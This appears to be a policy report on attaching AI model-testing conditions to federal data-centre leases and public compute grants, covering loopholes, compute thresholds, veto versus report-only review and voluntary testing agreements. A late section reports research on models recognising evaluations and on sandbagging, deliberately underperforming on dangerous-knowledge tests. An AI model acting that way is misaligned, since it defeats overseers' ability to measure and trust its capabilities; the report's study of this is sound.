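A testing clause in a lease protects mainly against a company that changes its mind. It offers little protection if the government changes its mind, because the government holds the right to test and could let it lapse. A later administration could agree with the company to delete the clause, or never ask for a model. The public could do little about it, since outsiders generally cannot enforce a government lease.

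Enforcement would be awkward even for a willing government. Brookfield expects about 30% of the $100 billion at Paducah to go on construction and power, or about $30 billion in structures that cannot be moved. The company could not easily abandon the site to avoid a test, but the government would also be reluctant to evict it and leave Kentucky with an empty data centre. Smaller penalties written into the lease, such as a higher rent for each month of refusal, would be a more credible threat than eviction.

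A lease would also need to allow for reorganisations. Biden's clause referred to the director of the AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name twice. The lease should name the institute "or its successor" and specify who does the testing if there is no successor.

A voluntary agreement is formally the weakest kind, because either side can end it, but in this case it lasted longer than the compulsory version. The new administration had no reason to abolish it, since it placed few burdens or commitments on the companies. Its durability depends on keeping the demands light.

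The best arrangement for federal land would combine two of these: a statute requiring a testing term in every frontier data-centre lease, and a lease that turns the term into specific duties. The statute would stop a later Secretary from quietly waiving the term, and the lease would bind the company. The statute would need a majority in Congress, and a Congress willing to pass it might prefer a law covering every developer, on federal land or not. The lease clause alone is the realistic choice for a president who wants testing but lacks the votes, provided that companies sign before the next election.

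### Did the terms spread?

Supporters could hope that the first testing clause would set a precedent, because government lawyers reuse old contracts and officials can tell a reluctant company that its competitors accepted the same terms. Biden's order is a poor test of this because it produced no known contract to copy, but we can still check whether the terms published in the order reappeared in later deals.

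Some of Biden's conditions survived. The department kept leasing its land for data centres through competitive solicitations as its approach, with developers paying for everything. It also kept the aim of protecting household electricity bills, which Biden had made a criterion for choosing winners. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* reports that the backers of the Paducah project presented it as fulfilling Trump's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge". The Savannah River plan includes a similar promise.

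The requirement for clean power did not last. Up to two gigawatts of new gas generation will supply Paducah. A larger project at Portsmouth, Ohio, another of the original 16 sites, would have 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation for a ten-gigawatt data centre. The department announced that deal in March 2026 with a consortium led by the Japanese company SoftBank and the utility American Electric Power, and it is part of a trade and investment agreement with Japan. Rigzone's account of the deal covers power plants, transmission lines and Japanese finance but does not mention testing of models, and neither do the reports on Paducah and Savannah River.

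The terms that reappeared were the ones Trump's officials wanted for their own reasons. They would probably have charged developers the full cost and promised to protect electricity bills even if Biden had never signed his order. Being in Biden's order did not help a term that the new administration did not want. The testing condition did not obviously spread abroad either, since the British and European compute programmes that published terms after January 2025 did not adopt one.

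One change of president does not show that precedent never works. A signed lease with a testing term, followed by a few uneventful tests, might persuade companies and officials where an unused provision could not. Savannah River and Paducah are possible places to try this. At Paducah, Brookfield was still discussing the use of the space with commercial partners in July 2026, so an AI developer might agree to testing as part of its contract before it moved in.

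## Which models and developers a condition would cover

Anyone drafting a testing clause for a federal lease or a supercomputer grant has to specify which models the developer must submit. A model-level condition, which covers only what the developer built or ran with the public compute, is easier to justify than a broader one. It is also easier to avoid, because the developer can move any stage of the work before release to another machine.

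### Ways around a model-level condition

If the clause covered "models trained on the public machine", Larkfield, the invented chemistry start-up, could use Isambard-AI for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model picks up its general abilities. It could then rent chips elsewhere for fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts the model to a task. Testers would receive the base model, but customers would use a fine-tuned version that nobody outside the company had examined. Renting chips for this last stage would cost little, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of chip-based controls.

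The remedy is to apply the duty to any model containing parameters trained with public compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a similar approach for the AI Act, treating everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as work on the same model. Different rules apply once another company modifies the model, so a funder would also need to require Larkfield to pass the duty on to anyone who buys the weights.

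Larkfield could also download a strong open-weight model and use its award for fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about 2.3 million GPU-hours, well above the largest award in Britain's 2026 open call. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggested that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, roughly the point at which general performance improves by about 2%. For the same model, that would still take about a million GPU-hours.

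Both figures are meant to detect a change in general ability. But Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning can make a large difference on narrow tasks, and skill with toxic chemicals is a narrow ability. A testing condition should therefore cover any fine-tuning in hazardous fields, however short.

Distillation is harder to cover. The developer trains a large "teacher" model on the public machine, then uses its answers to train a new "student" model elsewhere. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so a rule that follows the weights would miss it. When developers count a student's training compute, the European Commission lets them leave out the compute that trained the teacher, although they must include the compute used to generate private training data, even data they discard. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut training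 compute by up to a factor of ten. A clause could cover students that the recipient deliberately trained on a covered model's output, but the funder would depend mostly on the developer's own records to find them.

A firm might also use public compute only for small experiments. It could use 10,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, then apply the best one in a private run hundreds of times larger. UKRI welcomes such work on its entry-level Gateway route, whose purposes include testing new algorithms. Only knowledge would pass to the larger model, not weights or outputs. The Commission excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", and funders would be sensible to do the same, because nobody could work out how much the experiments had contributed to the final model.

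Splitting one large request into several smaller ones is a particular problem for tiered access. UKRI doesn't limit how many Gateway applications an organisation or researcher can make, though each of a researcher's applications must stand alone. Projects that have used over 90% of their hours can also request 50% more, so ten Gateway awards could grow to 150,000 GPU-hours without any one exceeding 15,000. The limited supply of hours and the priority for new users would slow this, but a funder should still add up the hours an organisation and its affiliates receive across all public machines over a year or two.

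Developers can also spread a single training run over several clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises this as a problem for governments that want to restrict dangerous training, because each cluster might be small enough to be legal. It matters less for a testing condition, because doing any share of the training on a public machine could be enough to trigger the duty to test, so the funder doesn't need to find out the run's total compute.

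### What the wording of Executive Order 14141 would have covered

Biden's order on federal land, which Trump revoked in July 2025, shows how far careful wording can extend a model-level condition. The evaluation clause in the Federal Register text covers models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". "Modified" covers fine-tuning of someone else's model, and "run" covers a model trained elsewhere that the company uses to serve customers from the site. The clause also covers models that people handle while working there, which might include a model that staff at the site train remotely on other chips.

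| What the developer does | Clause covering models "trained on the public machine" | The order's wording, applied to that machine or site | Developer-level condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trains there, fine-tunes elsewhere | Base model only | Base model, plus the released version if it runs there | Released model |
| Fine-tunes an outside model there | Unclear | The fine-tuned model | The fine-tuned model, if it counts as advanced |
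| Trains a teacher there, distils elsewhere | Teacher only | Teacher, plus the student if it runs there | Both, if they count as advanced |
| Experiments there, trains its main model elsewhere | Experimental models only | Experimental models, plus the main model if it runs there | Main model |

The order's wording would have come close to a condition on the whole developer for a company that trains and serves its products from one federal site. A company with several data centres could have kept a sensitive model off the federal site.

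The wording was also too broad in places. The clause set no minimum size and would have covered an open-weight model that a start-up had downloaded and merely stored at the site. Testers would probably have ignored such a copy, because the stated purpose was to assess "national-security or other significant risks", but a better clause would exclude it.

### When a tenant trains the model

The testing clause bound the data centre's owner or operator, although others might do the training. The order's selection criteria mentioned training by "third-party partners", and it said the leasing rules should generally not require the owner, the operator and the companies working on the site to be the same.

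If an AI company had rented a hall in a property firm's data centre, installed its own chips and trained a model, it could plausibly have counted as an operator, because the order's definition of a data centre included "a dedicated space" within a building. But it would have had no duty if its only contract was with the landlord, since the order bound only companies that had contracted with the government.

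The landlord could pass on a request from the institute, and the tenant could refuse without breaking any agreement with the government. The landlord could argue that it had signed the memorandum as required, and it would be unlikely to evict a tenant whose rent made up much of its income.

A better lease would bar the landlord from admitting a large AI company until it had signed its own testing agreement with the institute. If the tenant rented out chips in turn, the same rule could apply to its biggest customers. The rule would have to apply only to companies above a minimum size, because the order also told owners to plan to offer spare computing to start-ups "on nondiscriminatory terms". Landlords and cloud companies already bill by usage, so they could identify customers above the minimum without looking at what anyone was training.

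### What a developer-level condition adds

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models, because the developers change more slowly than their models do. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

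Another concern is that models could be dangerous in combination. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no specialist knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Either could look acceptable alone. Testers who can see only the model trained on public compute would miss this risk, but a developer-level condition would let them examine both.

However, Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about legislation, and their $1 billion threshold would exempt Larkfield and probably almost every other user of a public supercomputer. A funder could drop the spending threshold and apply the duty to whoever accepts the compute, but it would then be hard to define "the developer". A grant to a university's medical school could cover the computer science department's models. In a consortium, someone has to decide which members the duty binds. Under the AI Act,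 the coordinator is typically the responsible developer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A funder that copied this rule could bind the Italian company leading EUROPA and none of its partners.

A company could also set up a subsidiary to receive the award, so the definition would need to include affiliates, as California's revenue test does. A duty to submit "all advanced models" would still require a definition of "advanced", and most drafters would use a FLOP threshold.

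### How much compute a grant buys

The European Commission's formula for training compute multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Isambard-AI's chips are of the same generation as Nvidia's H100, for which the Commission uses a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training achieves about 40% of that peak, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

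At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a 10,000-hour Gateway award provides about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Running about 5,300 chips, nearly all of Isambard-AI, for 90 days would provide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Compute used | GPU-hours | Approximate FLOP | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.14% |
| Larkfield's award | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
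| Largest award in the 2026 open call | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| About 5,300 chips for 90 days | 11.4 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 165% |

Changing the 40% assumption would change the results, but not enough to change the conclusions. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which would raise every total by about a quarter. Apertus, the Swiss public model, achieved roughly 3.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, judging by its team's figures. At that speed the 90-day run would still reach about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The calculation also assumes that the developer uses all its hours for one model, with no failed runs or experiments.

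Even the 90-day run would not produce a model at today's frontier. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, around 20 models appeared to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and none was known to have passed 10²⁶. The largest runs of 2026 probably used much more, but leading developers rarely publish the totals.

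Ordinary British compute awards fall far below the EU's threshold, so a testing tier copied from the AI Act would never apply to them. The Commission's guidelines include a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough sign that a language or image model is general-purpose. That equals about 70,000 GPU-hours and would be a much more useful starting point for a light test. Public supercomputers already meter GPU-hours, so the funder could write the tiers in hours and avoid arguments about FLOP.

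### Compute as a proxy for danger

The main argument for a compute trigger is that a model's training compute is linked to its ability. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But it limits its claim of a strong link between compute and ability to models of a given type.

The link between training compute and capability can fail when the type of model changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than earlier methods, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, no more than seven Gateway awards would provide. AlphaFold 2 isn't a weapon, but it shows that a leading scientific model can take far less compute to train than a chatbot, and so could a model that helps design a pathogen. Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked,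 allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10²³ FLOP would help only a little, because a biology project with 60,000 GPU-hours would still fall below it. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover the project's model at any size. The Commission lists a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to simulate weather or physical systems as an example outside those rules, and a specialised protein model seems legally similar.

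Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what general models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics because it could spend longer working on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times more compute can usually make up for training it with about 100 times less. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore treats training thresholds as a useful first screen that cannot govern what happens to a model afterwards.

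### Testing for ability instead

The alternative is to base the duty on what a model can do. This would cover a small dangerous model and exempt a large harmless one, but officials would have to test each model to learn whether the duty applied to it. If the 2026 open call had split its 8 million hours into the smallest permitted awards, it would have supported 160 projects. One light test per project, at one to two weeks each, would take a single team three to six years.

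Letting developers report their own results would be cheaper, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under regulation. They also note that such abilities are hardest to identify during training, which is when a funder would most want to know about them.

The AI Act combines the two approaches. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold can try to prove, with evidence such as benchmark scores, that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities". The burden of proof is on the developer. But the Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so this test would work better for general chatbots than for an otherwise mediocre model with one dangerous skill.

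For public compute, the application form offers a cheaper way to screen projects. It could ask applicants whether they will train on data about pathogens or toxins, or build tools for finding software flaws. Those who answer yes would undergo a light test, whatever the size of their award, and experts would do further work only if the result was worrying. Applicants might lie, but a false statement is easier to punish than a failure to discover a problem.

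### Matching the scope to the support

A model-level condition suits supercomputer time because the government has supplied a measurable share of the computing used to build a particular model. It can fairly ask to see that model, its later versions, and any models deliberately built to copy its abilities. It has a weaker claim on Larkfield's coding assistant, which used none of the public hours. Free hours for the chemistry model did let Larkfield spend its own money on the assistant, as supporters of a wider condition can point out. But any grant frees up money in this way, and 10,000 free hours would be a poor reason to inspect everything a company makes.

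The reply is stronger for subsidies, because a government that pays part of a company's cloud bill often cannot see which training run the money supported. A developer-level condition seems fair if public money covers a large share of the company's total computing costs, perhaps half. Below that, the duty could apply only to the model named in the application. UKRI already asks businesses doing applied research to state their project's costs, so asking for their total computing bill would add little paperwork.

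The case for a developer-level condition is strongest on federal land, because the biggest companies have other data centres and can easily keep a model off the site. A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would exempt smaller tenants. Companies would object that they pay market rent and build everything themselves, so the government would be giving them less than it gives a supercomputer user and asking more of them. That objection is a good one if the site is only one of many a company uses, but much weaker if the company needs the site's electricity supply to train its next flagship model. Where the government cannot get a developer-level condition, wording like Biden's, extended to large tenants and to models derived from those at the site, would still cover most of what a company trains or serves from there.

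## Should government be able to block a release, or only report?

After choosing which models a testing clause covers, its drafters have to decide what happens when a model does badly on a test. The consequences can range from a private letter to a ban, and a funder can combine several.

- A private report to the developer. Its engineers can fix a fault before launch, but if they ignore the report, nobody outside the company will know.
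- A report to government. Officials can tell hospitals or banks to prepare, even if they have no say over the model.
- Publication. Customers and journalists can put pressure on the company, though testers have to leave out details that would help an attacker.
- A duty to respond. The developer must state in writing what it will change, with reasons for anything it leaves alone.
- Delay. The developer must wait a fixed number of days before release.
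- A veto. The government can forbid the release.

A scheme that stops at a duty to respond is still information-only testing, because the developer makes the final decision.

### The American AI Security Act

In September 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced a bill with a conditional veto. He introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered" models in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

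Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. President Trump's June order provides only for voluntary cyber tests and cannot, under its own terms, be read as requiring preclearance.

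The review would take 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

That default determines whether developers or the public bear the burden of a slow review. Suppose five developers submit models in the same month and the NSA can finish only three reviews in 60 days. A licensing law would make the other two developers wait, while Gottheimer's bill would let them release their models without a finished review, leaving the public to bear the risk. The bill would therefore give the agency a strong reason to hire more testers and examine the most worrying models first.

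The default also gives developers a reason to answer questions slowly. To prevent that, the regulations should start the review period only when the NSA has a working model and all the documents it needs, and pause it while a developer is late with a reply. An agency about to miss its deadline might also rush out broad recommendations to avoid losing control. A recommendation that no engineer could carry out would amount to a ban, so developers would want a way to contest such recommendations.

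Sixty days is at least realistic, because it would leave a month or more for expert work after tests like UK AISI's first two stages.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which leaves very little time. Gottheimer could reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers, but the president, who ruled out compulsory licensing in his order, could refuse to sign it.

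### Other bills that would let government stop a release

An earlier bill, which also lapsed, would have set up a review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

By December 2026 Congress had several newer versions to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress its own draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The table takes the FRONTIER Act's trigger from the version described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

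| Proposal | Who could stop a release | When |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | After a review of up to 60 days, if the developer has not carried them out |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Always, until it approves the model |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | If the model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
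| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | If there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for blocking a release, partly because the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control. A safety institute's findings alone would rarely meet that standard. For example, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on an undefended network, and a judge would want to know how likely a real attack was. The draft would protect developers well against arbitrary decisions, but it might allow government to act only when the danger was already obvious.

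Republicans on the House Science Committee have proposed testing without giving government the power to block a release. Their bill, H.R. 9363 (2026), would provide for classified or unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements.

US officials have meanwhile restricted models without any of these laws. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that they put export controls on Anthropic's models in June after researchers found that users could get around the safeguards. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit who received GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.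 A statutory veto would at least come with a deadline and stated grounds.

### The argument for a veto

A developer that delays a release loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor, but if it releases a model that helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on other people. Even an honest company will therefore sometimes release a model when the public would rather it waited.

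In a June 2026 press release, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Gottheimer said that "good actors" had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but that nobody could count on every developer to do so. CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* reports that he wants government to tell developers "This is OK" or "Make these changes" before a release. At a Washington event in November, he said that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

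The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants government to have the authority to halt the deployment of "catastrophically risky" models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A veto is most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release.

### The argument for information only

To block a model fairly, officials need to know in advance which results count as too dangerous. In October 2024, AISI described a long-term goal of defining thresholds, matching each one to a set of tests and deciding beforehand which scores would exceed it, but it had only begun the work. Without such thresholds, a veto depends on officials' judgement of evidence that AISI thought too immature to certify a model as safe.

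A veto would also make developers more guarded than a compulsory test alone. AISI wants to be a "constructive partner" that tells companies which attacks get through their safeguards, but if its testers could also block a release, companies' lawyers would probably want to review everything their engineers told AISI.

It also matters who controls the decision. The White House recently asked officials at the US testing centre, CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials cited in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the government might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Congress had already begun asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. A White House that favoured the industry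 could approve every model, and one in a dispute with a company could hold up that company's models. Publishing the test results gives some protection against both.

### Have test results changed releases?

The power to block a release adds little if developers act on testers' findings, and there is good evidence that developers sometimes do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described working with the British and American institutes. US testers found security flaws in an OpenAI agent product, which the company said it fixed within one business day. UK AISI's testers found ways round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which led to further repairs. Anthropic said government testers had found weaknesses in its filters for dangerous requests, including one serious enough that it redesigned part of the system.

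These are the companies' own accounts, and a company is more likely to publicise a report it acted on than one it ignored. They also describe repairs to safeguards, not launches that a company cancelled or postponed. Fixing a filter can take a day and costs little. If the model itself has become very good at designing toxins, the developer may have to retrain it, restrict who can use it or give up the release.

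The June export controls kept a product off the market through government compulsion, not because a company responded to a report. It is also unclear whether UK AISI's test prompted the tighter protections that OpenAI reported in the released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Testing without the power to block a release therefore looks adequate when the problem is weak safeguards on a hosted model. It is much less reassuring when the danger comes from the model's underlying abilities, or when the developer plans to publish the weights.

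### What a veto does when the test makes mistakes

Suppose developers submit 20 models, 2 of which are dangerous. The test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, a veto based on this test stops 1.4 dangerous models (70% of 2) and 1.8 safe ones (10% of 18). The other 0.6 dangerous models go on sale after passing a government test.

More than half of the blocked models are safe, even though the test is right far more often than wrong, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. The balance depends heavily on the assumptions.

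| Assumptions | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 dangerous; test catches 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Same models; better test (90%, 5%) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Same models; weaker test (40%, 10%) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Same models; overcautious test (70%, 30%) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 1 of 160 dangerous; original test (70%, 10%) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 15.9 |

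The last row is closest to an ordinary compute programme, because Britain's 2026 open call could have supported 160 awards of the smallest size. In that row, a veto would block about 23 safe projects for each dangerous one.

A veto would still do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model does more than 23 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. Releasing a model that provides a working recipe for a nerve agent would easily exceed that ratio. But a veto prevents less harm if an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere.

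Information-only testing flags the same models but leaves the decision to the developer, who may know which warnings are wrong. In the original example, if developers held back 80% of the dangerous models that the test flags and 20% of the safe ones, they would stop 1.12 dangerous models and 0.36 safe ones. A veto would stop 0.28 more dangerous models but also block 1.44 more safe ones, about five for each additional dangerous model stopped. If developers held back only 30% of the flagged dangerous models, they would stop 0.42, and the case for a veto would be much stronger.

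A short delay can reduce the harm from false alarms. Testers could hold the 3.2 flagged models for a few weeks and give each an expert test. If that second test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, the government would block 1.26 dangerous models and 0.18 safe ones. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both teams fail to draw out the same hidden ability, the second test will catch fewer dangerous models than calculated here.

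### How reliable are the tests?

The percentages in these examples are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure. Finding a test's error rate requires knowing which models were dangerous, and the most direct way to find out could cause harm. AISI therefore uses safer tasks as stand-ins and has experts check that they are appropriate.

AISI's 2024 account gives reasons to expect that tests will sometimes understate and sometimes overstate a model's ability. The light automated tests have low accuracy and may miss a model's best performance. AISI did not know how often they would clear a model that a deeper test would flag. Expert red teams usually try each scenario only once. A model's results can also vary greatly between types of cyber task, so a poor score on one type does not show that the model is harmless. But testers can overstate a model's ability if they tune their methods on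 the same tasks they later use to score it.

Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The same year, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that models were less likely to act deceptively when their written reasoning showed they thought they were being tested.

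A developer would have much less to gain from cheating on a safety test if the result were only a confidential report than if the government could block the release. Cheating is the biggest concern in tests of how a model chooses to behave. Tests of hacking skill are harder to fool, because the model would have to fail deliberately at something it can do. But *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models can be prompted to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests, and a developer facing a veto would have a reason to train a model to do the same.

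This would probably lower the catch rate, as in the weaker-test row of the table, where most of the dangerous models pass. Under a veto, those models would appear to have official approval, so any government that adopts one should say plainly that passing does not mean a model is safe.

### Why a contract veto is weaker

A funder could write a veto into the terms of a compute award, so that Larkfield may not release its chemistry model if the testers object. If Larkfield released it anyway, the funder could close its account, refuse future awards and demand its money back. But if a GPU-hour is worth $2.50, Larkfield's million hours are worth $2.5 million, which a company with a valuable product or a rich buyer could pay.

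A statute can make defiance much more expensive. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day on a company that defied an emergency order to shut down a system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The maximum daily penalty is eight times the value of Larkfield's whole award. The bill would not apply to a company as small as Larkfield, because it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

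The funder could also ask a court to forbid the release. Courts in Britain and the US usually award money for a broken contract, but they can order a party to keep its promise when money would be a poor substitute, as it would be if a dangerous model were released. The funder would have to learn of the plan and get to court before the release. A contract binds only the people who signed it, so a buyer of the model could ignore the veto unless Larkfield had to include it in the sale contract.

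A veto in a compute contract would therefore cause most of the same problems as a statutory veto, including false alarms and less candid engineers, but with a much weaker threat behind it. A fixed delay, a report to both the developer and the government, and a written response are easier to justify as conditions for public compute. The recipient would have less reason to break these terms, since it could still release its model after a few weeks.

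Contracts could take effect sooner than legislation, however. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, whereas a funder's next round of awards could include a delay and a duty to respond.

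## From voluntary testing agreements to contract terms

Anyone drafting testing terms for a compute award can start from the agreements that governments and developers have made since 2023. Developers entered into them voluntarily, and most are worded too loosely for a court to enforce.

### What developers have promised

The voluntary agreements began with a statement at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, involving ten countries, the EU and ten companies and published in full in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together on tests. Governments also accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", before and after release. No company promised to hand over a model, but the UK government's press release presented the outcome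 as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to companies.

The US obtained a more specific promise in August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* considered the agreements deeper than the safety commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden White House, because they let the government review models. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* pointed out that companies would face no penalties for breaking the memoranda, as they would have under California's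 proposed SB 1047.

In May 2026 the Trump administration extended the voluntary testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan, according to NIST. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the testing centre still lacked permanent legal standing. Meta and Amazon Web Services, which both took part at Bletchley, were not among the five companies with agreements.

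The UK government signed separate memoranda with the same developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) expresses a shared intention to foster responsible development. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. It also raises the possibility of OpenAI joining AI Growth Zones, where the government helps data-centre developers with planning and electricity. The OpenAI memorandum therefore covers both infrastructure and model security, but does not make one depend on the other.

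Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, agreeing to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. But the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competitive process. Under a testing condition, by contrast, a developer that refused the test would lose the award.

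The pledges of September 2026 gave government testers no new access. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The White House accord signed later that month relies on internal controls and outside auditors.

| Agreement | Promise on testing | Binding? | Text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Governments and companies will collaborate on tests | No | Yes |
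| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release | No | Announced without the text |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Shared intention to foster responsible development | Memoranda usually are not | Yes |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Work with UK AISI "may include" more information sharing | No | Yes |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" | No | Yes |
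| US with five developers, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release, including in classified settings | Voluntary | Announced without the text |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Third-party evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Public statements only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No | Yes |

The British texts are public but vague. The American promises sound firmer, but their wording isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken one.

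### When access failed

In 2024, a committee of MPs reported that the British institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused access, because it considered refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The Bletchley text gives that accusation little support, since a developer could endorse everything in it and still refuse to share its model.

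By June 2026 the institute had early access, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the government told Parliament this was because developers respected the institute. In September, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, retelling a Politico report, quoted a senior official's reason: "Because they're American companies". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request.

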